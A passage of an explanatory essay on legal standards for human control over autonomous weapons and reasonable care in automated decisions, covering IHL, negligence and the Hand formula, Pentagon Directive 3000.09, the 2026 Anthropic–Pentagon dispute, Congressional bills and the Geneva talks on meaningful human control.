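# Human Control over Weapons and Reasonable Care in Automated Decisions: How the Legal Standards Work

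## How the law judges control and care

Armies, companies and public agencies increasingly leave decisions to machines or act on software's recommendations. When such a decision kills or injures someone, courts and governments have to judge how much a human should have done to prevent it. The law they use is mostly older than the technology, and its standards are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. The key phrases in the weapons debate are "meaningful human control", which campaigners began to demand in 2013, and "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon uses in its directive on autonomy in weapons. For cars, chatbots and other civilian systems, courts look at whether someone took "reasonable care" or whether a product was defective.

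Suppose a commander launches a weapon that searches an area for enemy radars and strikes whatever matches its stored description of one, and it destroys the radar of a civilian airport. Suppose also that a company's driving software steers a car into a stopped truck. Nobody chose to hit the airport or the truck. A lawyer examining the strike would ask what the commander knew and checked before the launch, and whether it was reasonable to expect that only lawful targets would set the weapon off. If the commander fell far enough short of that standard, the launch may have been a crime. A lawyer examining the crash would ask whether the company designed and tested its software as a reasonable firm would have, and the stakes would be mostly financial.

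### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 75 miles an hour is a rule, so drivers can know before they set out what it forbids. "Drive carefully" is a standard, and what it requires on a particular bend on a wet evening is settled only when a police officer, judge or jury looks back at what the driver did.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between the two as largely a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them later. People are also more likely to do what the law wants when it costs them little to find out what that is. By this reasoning, a rule is worth the extra cost of writing it when the same situation comes up often, as it does on a motorway.

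New technology seldom offers that kind of repetition. Lawmakers do not yet know which precautions work, and a rule that requires a particular sensor or test may be out of date within a few years. Firms may also do only what the rule requires and stop thinking about safety. A standard avoids these problems by putting off the decision about which precautions to require. Standards also appeal to diplomats because governments that disagree about substance can still accept a phrase such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the compromise wording in the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons.

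Montana's experience in the 1990s shows the trouble that putting off the decision can cause. The state had no numerical daytime speed limit, and drivers had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". In March 1996 a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour. The road was dry and almost empty, though narrow and hilly in places. The patrolman ticketed Stanko and a jury convicted him, but the patrolman offered no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the case reached the state's highest court, the judges asked Montana's attorney general how fast someone in a sound car on a clear, dry road could go and be sure of staying within the law, and the attorney general could only answer that it depended.

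In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision as too vague. Drivers had no fair notice of what was criminal, and about 190 patrol officers were each applying their own judgment. The statute listed factors such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road, but assigned them no weights. The vote was four to three, according to Deseret News' *Montana's Speed Law Too Vague, Court Says* (1998). Montana then adopted a fixed limit of 75 miles an hour on its interstates, according to Deseret News' *Sky No Longer the Limit on Montanabahn*.

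The Montana Supreme Court's ruling was narrow. It left in place the state's laws against careless and reckless driving, which are also standards. The court objected to punishing people for speed alone without telling them what speed was illegal. The doctrine it applied concerns penal statutes, while juries in civil cases routinely decide what was "reasonable." Lists of factors without weights are a more general problem, because two honest officials can apply the same list to the same facts and disagree.

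### The duties in war

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, regardless of who started it. Much of it is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol had 175 state parties by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The main duties in an attack (distinction, proportionality and precautions) still bind those countries because these duties are also customary law, which states must follow whether or not they have joined the treaty.

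Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a hotel that qualifies while troops sleep there may stop qualifying when they leave.

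Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those that an attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective. Under its rule of proportionality, an attack is also unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. Proportionality depends on the civilian harm and military advantage that the attacker could expect beforehand, whatever happened afterwards.

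Article 57 requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Where circumstances permit, they must give civilians an effective warning.

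Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Manufacturers have no duty under this article.

"Feasible" and "excessive" are standards in the sense described above, and soldiers have applied them for decades. Autonomous weapons add a problem of timing. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes them as weapons that, once a human activates them, strike when their sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not choose the particular object and likely will not know exactly when or where the strike will occur. The ICRC concludes that the commander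 must judge every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes before a strike occurs.

How hard it is to avoid harming civilians depends on the target. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. But if a weapon responds to a model of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, fleeing civilians may be driving the same model. The ICRC compares using a weapon to "blind firing" when its users cannot understand or predict what will set it off.

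Governments do not have to accept this reading. It rests partly on the view that an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, and the ICRC, which also wants a new treaty that includes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, acknowledges that opinions differ on when an attack begins and what counts as one. But the other view has a problem too. If an attack began only when the weapon found its target, the legal judgments would be required when no human was making any. The duty to call off an attack raises a similar difficulty, because it does little good if nobody is watching or able to intervene. Nobody can stop an artillery shell after it is fired either, but the gunner has at least chosen where it will land.

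### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers often describe human involvement using the idea of a "loop", the cycle in which a system detects something, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

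When a decision-support system recommends a target for someone to approve, that person is in the loop. The automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles usually have a human on the loop, an operator who supervises them and can cancel an attack. A landmine has no human in or on the loop. Mines meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which does not require artificial intelligence, but the organisation reports that operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. In civilian life, the driver of a partly automated car is on the loop, and a doctor who decides whether to follow a program's advice is in the loop.

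These labels describe a person's position, not the quality of the supervision. An analyst who approves a target every few seconds, with no time to look at the evidence, is in the loop but may have far less real control than an officer who is only on the loop but has a minute to spare and a clear radar picture. People also tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is known as automation bias. None of the four articles of the Protocol mentions a loop, and a commander who personally approved a strike can still have failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

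### Negligence

In civil law, the ordinary route to compensation is negligence, under which people must pay for harm they cause by carelessness. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains how it works in the United States, where the details vary by state. The injured person must prove that a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage are each more likely than not.

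Duty is rarely disputed, because courts usually recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. The company that sold the driving software would struggle to deny that it owed a duty of care to people on the road.

Breach means failing to take reasonable care, and most lawsuits depend on it. The standard is objective, so a newly licensed teenager has to drive as well as a reasonable driver. Choi argues that an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models would likewise have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows. Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence, because the whole industry may be careless. Much depends on the comparator, the person or system that a court measures the conduct against.

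Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was a foreseeable enough result of that conduct for liability to be fair. A developer may argue that a user misused the system or that another firm retrained it. Choi thinks the retraining argument can be strong if the model's behaviour changed substantially. He gives much less credit to the claim that the AI was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation, because a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls could foresee harm of that general kind.

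In negligence, damage usually means bodily injury or harm to property. Courts often reject claims for lost profits alone or for distress without physical harm. A firm can therefore test its software badly for years without being liable if the software injures no one and damages no property.

Doctors and lawyers are a special case because courts generally compare them with the established practice of their profession, and following a respectable minority school of thought is enough. Choi considers this standard arguably a better fit for AI developers, whose methods are still changing fast. One worry is that developers would then set their own standard. Choi responds that they would have to explain their customs in court and would still be liable for plainly unacceptable practices.

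### The Hand formula

Judges have tried to say more precisely how much care is reasonable. The best-known attempt is in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge called the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

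B < P × L

Suppose a flaw in driving software gives each car a 1 in 20,000 chance, over its lifetime, of hitting a stopped truck, and the average crash does $2 million of harm. The expected loss (P × L) is $2,000,000 ÷ 20,000, or $100 per car. If an extra sensor costing $60 per car (B) would prevent these crashes, leaving it out is negligent because B is less than P × L.

Small changes in these estimates reverse the result. If the chance of a crash is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss falls to $40 and the company may leave the sensor out. If the chance is 1 in 20,000 but the sensor prevents only half the crashes, it costs $60 and prevents $50 of expected harm, so the company may again leave it out. With a new system, perhaps nobody knows P to within a factor of two or three, and the company has most of the data that could narrow the estimate.

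Hand put no numbers into the formula. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour where crews were constantly moving barges, the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was an excuse for the absence. The court did not decide whether the same was true at night. So the formula is more a way of organising an argument than a calculation courts perform.

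Sometimes a legislature has already decided what reasonable care requires. If a driver breaks a traffic safety law and hits someone, many courts treat the violation itself as proof of unreasonable conduct, a doctrine called negligence per se. A rule then replaces the standard in deciding breach, though the injured person must still prove causation and damage. Complying with an official safety standard does not give a defendant the same certainty. According to Choi, compliance with such standards for AI could be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care.

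### Defective products

Product liability is based on the condition of the product, and the injured person often does not have to prove that anyone was careless. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) lists three kinds of defect that American courts recognise. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, as when one bottle of soda in a batch explodes, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect is in the design itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger or how to avoid it.

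Copies of a program are normally identical, so disputes about software tend to be about design or warnings. Courts judge design by one of two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs costs and benefits and looks for a reasonable alternative design that would have made the product reasonably safe. The $60 sensor could be part of such a design, and the calculation would be much like Hand's. The two tests can lead to different results. A car that brakes for most stopped trucks might pass the risk-utility test but fail the consumer-expectations test because buyers expected it to brake for all of them.

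Choi observes that reasonableness now governs most of product liability, so it is less strict in practice than it is reputed to be. He also notes that AI may not be a "product" when a team continuously manages it behind the scenes.

The body of law that applies affects who pays. Selbst argues that if a doctor relies on a program when deciding to discharge a patient, the case is still one of malpractice, because the doctor made the decision and ought to understand the tool. Moving such cases entirely into product liability would let professionals "disclaim their duties of care by buying a fancier computer". But Selbst also expects negligence law to work badly here. These tools are useful because they find patterns that people cannot see, so the user often cannot tell a mistake from an insight. If no amount of care by the user would have caught the error, the user was not negligent, and the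 patient gets nothing from that claim. This argument is strongest where the user has nothing to check the output against, and weaker for a driver, who can see a truck ahead.

### Who owes the duty and who can enforce it

The table lists the main duties. A deployer is the firm or agency that puts a system to use, such as a hospital or a taxi company, and an operator is the person who supervises or uses it while it runs.

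| Who | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Review new weapons; make sure its forces follow IHL | Other states, by diplomacy or in an international court with jurisdiction |
| Commander | Verify targets, limit civilian harm, call off unlawful attacks | Military and civilian criminal courts; the International Criminal Court where it has jurisdiction |
| Operator of a weapon | Attack only lawful targets; stop an attack that proves unlawful, where possible | The same criminal courts |
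| Operator of a civilian system | Reasonable care while using it | The injured person |
| Maker of a civilian system | Reasonable care in design and testing; no defects; adequate warnings | The injured person; safety regulators |
| Deployer of a civilian system | Reasonable care in choosing and running it; liability for negligent employees | The injured person; regulators in some fields |

War and civilian life differ most in the right-hand column. Someone hurt in the car crash can sue and use the lawsuit to obtain the company's test records. The family of someone killed in the airport strike usually cannot. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state that violates the rules liable to pay compensation, but it gives individuals no procedure for claiming it. American law lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. Criminal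 courts can try the commander, but Article 85 requires wilful conduct for the gravest violations, and ordinary carelessness does not meet that standard. The commander may therefore face no penalty beyond military discipline for a mistake that would cost a carmaker millions in damages.

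## The Pentagon directive on human judgment over weapons

The United States governs its autonomous weapons mainly through an internal policy, Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January. According to Breaking Defense, the revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart, a working group and ethical principles for AI, but no major new limits. Inside Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who led the work, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) wrote that the new version seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal.

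### The categories

The directive classifies weapons by what an operator still has to do once the weapon is switched on. An autonomous weapon system is one that can then choose and attack targets by itself. Weapons with a human on the loop also count as autonomous. The department calls them operator-supervised if they are designed to let the operator stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

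A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It can still perform other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking possible targets, timing the shot and steering itself at the end of its flight. "Fire and forget" missiles can qualify even though nobody guides them after launch, but their crews must use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker, when it switches on, will find only the chosen target.

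A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A drone is therefore acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if an officer sends it against a column of tanks she has picked out on a screen, but as an autonomous one if she sends it to find and destroy any tank of a given model in a valley.

The directive does not cover mines, although they meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. It also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion probably covers much of the software that only recommends targets.

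### Judgment by design and care in use

The main duty, in paragraph 1.2.a, is to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The directive does not define "appropriate", but some of its detailed requirements help show what it means. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and know how to turn its functions on and off.

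Paragraph 1.2.b separately requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when to use force). The directive doesn't say whose conduct to measure that care against, and it gives an injured person no right to sue. In both respects it differs from the "reasonable care" standard of negligence law, despite the similar wording.

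Meeting the design duty does not guarantee meeting the duty of care. For example, a weapon with a clear display and a working off switch may satisfy the design duty, but a commander who launches it towards a crowded town without checking the area still breaches the duty of care.

Neither duty requires a human to approve each attack. The weapon has to allow human judgment, but that judgment can come well before the shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "human judgment" means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, sets a two-hour limit and launches a weapon that then finds its own targets can therefore have exercised human judgment. The directive also sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if it banned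 them. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit developing or using them, contrary to a number of news reports.

In June 2026 a department official claimed that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is wrong about the directive, though it may be a fair description of current practice. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), there were no known reports that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the department had never directly denied such a deployment.

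### Testing

The testing requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Engineers must check that the hardware and software work as designed. Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

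After the first operational trials, testers continue to collect data from the weapon and check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. If an update creates a new operating state, the department's testing director can order further trials to see how the weapon behaves in that state.

The directive requires the department to "minimize" failures but sets no maximum failure rate. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not mean pursuing the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. Like the Hand formula, this approach weighs the risk of harm against the burden of avoiding it, but the department decides for itself what is acceptable, whereas a court reviews the defendant's weighing in a negligence case.

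Good testing also costs money. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Senior review and a ship's gun

Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, or putting the weapon into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

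At the first review, the officials look mainly at the design and the plans. They must verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, that its design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, they must verify that the weapon, its controls and the training have been shown to allow that judgment. They also need a full legal review and a system for spotting changes that could cause failures.

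Many weapons do not need review by these officials. A weapon avoids the senior review if the answer to any question in the directive's flow chart is "yes". The table applies those questions to a new radar-guided gun on a crewed warship. In its automatic mode, the gun detects incoming missiles, chooses which to shoot first and fires, while a sailor watches and can stop it.

| Question | Answer for the ship's gun |
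|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? | No |
| Is it a supervised weapon that attacks objects, to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks? | Yes, so it is exempt |
| Is it a supervised weapon that attacks objects, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels? | No, because the ship has a crew |
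| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming? | No |

So the gun doesn't need the senior officials' approval, even though it can select and destroy targets by itself. Its managers should record why it is exempt, and it must still meet the design duty, pass the tests and undergo legal review.

The exemption would no longer apply if the navy wanted the gun to fire automatically at people, because it covers only "materiel" targets. It also would not apply if the navy put the gun on a boat and sent it out to hunt enemy vessels, because that is not local defence. If the navy moved the gun to an uncrewed ship for the same defensive job, the gun would still be exempt, because a separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vessels.

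The exemption makes sense because an incoming missile leaves very little time to respond and the gun protects a limited area. But the sailor may have too little time to use the stop button, even if it works. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries with human crews shot down friendly aircraft.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the review and approval requirements, so the design duty and the law of war still apply.

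### The case for a flexible standard

The ship's gun is also the best argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined. If a sailor had to approve every shot, the gun might be too slow to save the ship. But a rule loose enough for the gun would be far too loose for a drone that searches for tanks near a town. In a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the American government argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level could vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. American diplomats have defended the same flexibility in treaty talks.

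Another American paper from 2018 argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and put fewer civilians at risk. If so, a rule that required more human involvement could lead to more deaths. But the benefits of automated targeting have to be shown for each weapon, so the case for flexibility depends heavily on testing.

Technology also changes faster than policy. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy on AI might be out of date within six months. Horowitz said the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology. Kaplow's reasoning about the cost of rules also supports policy that can adapt.

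### Uneven categories

A flexible standard still needs categories that people apply consistently, because a weapon's category determines whether it goes to senior review. The directive is weak on this point because it defines autonomous weapons by their ability to select their own targets, but semi-autonomous weapons by the department's intent to use them only against targets an operator has selected. A weapon that can act autonomously may therefore avoid review if the department does not plan to use that ability.

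Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each attack, which would put a human in the loop. Two armed forces could buy identical drones, and one could field them as autonomous and the other as semi-autonomous because their operating procedures differ.

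The directive addresses this by requiring commanders to get senior approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. But this safeguard depends on the military to police itself, and the barrier between exempt uses and those that need approval may be no more than a software setting or an order. The evidence is also limited, because Just Security relies on a company's account of its product and the Pentagon does not routinely publish its classification decisions. The example shows only that officials could apply the categories unevenly.

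The boundary can also move during a single attack. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

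Just Security adds that the department has not made clear how narrowly an operator must define a target group. The glossary partly answers this by ruling out general classes of target. It does not specify how long members still count as a group after they separate, or what level of confidence the drone needs to identify a tank as one of those members. The commander made a judgment about a formation that no longer exists, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the attack was semi-autonomous.

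The directive also focuses on individual weapons, while the software that supports weapons increasingly works across many of them. Just Security gives the example of AI agents that would combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where these agents fit in the directive's categories, though they could influence a decision to attack more than a missile's guidance system does.

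### Who decides and who can check

The Defense Department decides what level of judgment is appropriate. The military services do this when they design a weapon and train its operators, senior officials do it if there is a review, and commanders decide how to use the weapon. Nobody outside the government has a role in approving a weapon. Department lawyers advise on legality, and every member of the working group that supports the review is a federal employee or an active-duty service member.

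Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was then known to have gone through senior review. The department may have built no weapon that needed review, or it may have kept the reviews secret.

Three laws require the Pentagon to keep Congress informed. The 2024 defence law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 law requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the 2026 law also requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. The Congressional Research Service describes all three as duties to inform. None lets a committee block a weapon or a waiver, though Congress can still use funding or legislation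 to do so.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, published a survey of 10 officials working on 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its 10 posts.

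The survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of those were at an early stage. It tested compliance with a 2021 guidance memo, not with Directive 3000.09. But the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy, so a shortage of people who understand them also matters for the directive.

### The dispute with Anthropic

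In early 2026 the Pentagon fought with one of its suppliers over who could set limits on autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards in its contract against their use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's proposal to remove those safeguards. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

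Anthropic's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that using them to do so would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently.

A department official told NOTUS in June that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lay with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". In the government's view, a company should therefore not be able to veto a lawful military operation. The White House later added the practical argument that troops should not have to rely on a system that its supplier can disable or restrict.

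Anthropic wanted a rule, while the Pentagon wanted to keep its standard. The rule would have been easier to check, but it could have stayed in force after the technical problem that justified it was solved. If Anthropic had accepted "any lawful use," weapons would still have had to go through the directive's review, but Anthropic would have been relying on a policy that the department could waive or rewrite by itself. If the department did keep a human in the loop at all times, Anthropic's rule would have restricted it little in the short run, which suggests that the dispute was mainly about future weapons and who would decide about them.

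### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which took the government's side of that argument. It directs national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

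The memorandum also gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the secretary of defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. After that, the department must review the directive every year. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policies, which include adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers", but also ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it does not require the update to keep or remove the phrase.

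The department had not published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The January 2023 version is the latest public one, and outsiders don't know what an update would change.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask how the department would prevent harm from autonomous weapons under the new version, and argued that the update would increase the danger to civilians. One expert told Small Wars Journal (2026), "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. That is a good reason to expect testing for malfunctions, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that works as designed and attacks something it should not.

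The department is preparing to use many more of these systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would put the standard into law, so the department could not drop it without a vote in Congress. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive's design duty, which a weapon can meet by allowing human judgment even if nobody uses it.

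The bill would also require that an operator be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and it would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would write the existing review process into law and create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. It would ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

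The text still does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive left this undefined and that the department could rewrite the policy at any time. The committee's bill would fix the second problem but only part of the first. Records of how a weapon chose its targets would at least give investigators something to examine when judging whether human involvement had been adequate.

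Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed stricter rules in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". An uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operators would be barred from attacking any target that a human had not already selected. This last provision is clear enough for engineers to build and test, but it would remove one of the main military reasons for autonomous weapons, their ability to keep fighting when the enemy jams communications.

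On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, based on its own version and the one the House of Representatives passed in July. The two chambers' versions still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The provisions the committee approved in June will bind the Pentagon only if Congress includes them in the final bill and the president signs it.

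## The Geneva talks on meaningful human control

The Pentagon's directive binds only the Pentagon, but governments have been meeting in Geneva for more than a decade to look for wording that every military could accept. They began with the phrase "meaningful human control", which came from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. In an April 2013 paper on British policy towards "killer robots", the group asked governments to insist on meaningful human control over individual attacks.

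Almost every weapon is under some human control, if only because somebody switches it on. The group added the word "meaningful", which made clear that such minimal control was not enough, but it left governments to work out what would be.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any of the 128 members can take part. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

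### Attempts at a definition

Paul Scharre led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz later led its 2023 revision. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) proposed three components of such control. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They should know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Finally, designers must have tested the weapon, and the military must have trained its operators, well enough for their control to be effective. Horowitz and Scharre wanted the discussion to start from how soldiers use existing weapons. Artillery crews, for example, have long fired at targets they cannot see, and few people would say they lack control of their guns.

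A year later, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing for the Geneva delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They wanted predictable, reliable and transparent technology, users with accurate information about the result they seek, how the weapon works and where they are using it, and someone to be accountable afterwards. Their main addition was timely human action, including the ability to intervene. A crew that makes a well-informed decision and then loses contact with its weapon could meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard but would have more trouble meeting this one.

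The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to hold a stop button, but tracking is very demanding. If refugees take over some army trucks and a weapon keeps attacking that model of truck, the weapon fails the tracking condition because it has not responded to the fact that the reason for the attack has gone.

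The ICRC took a more practical approach in 2021. It proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's use. It also wanted to keep these weapons away from civilians and to require human supervisors who could intervene. An investigator could check many of these limits after a strike, for example by using a drone's flight log to see how long it was in the air. It's harder to establish whether the operator made a "conscious" decision.

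The CCW's members never adopted any of these definitions, though parts of all of them appear in the drafts that followed.

### The rolling text of December 2025

In 2023 the members asked the group of experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. Article 36's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) called an early version a good summary of the obligations needed to preserve meaningful human control.

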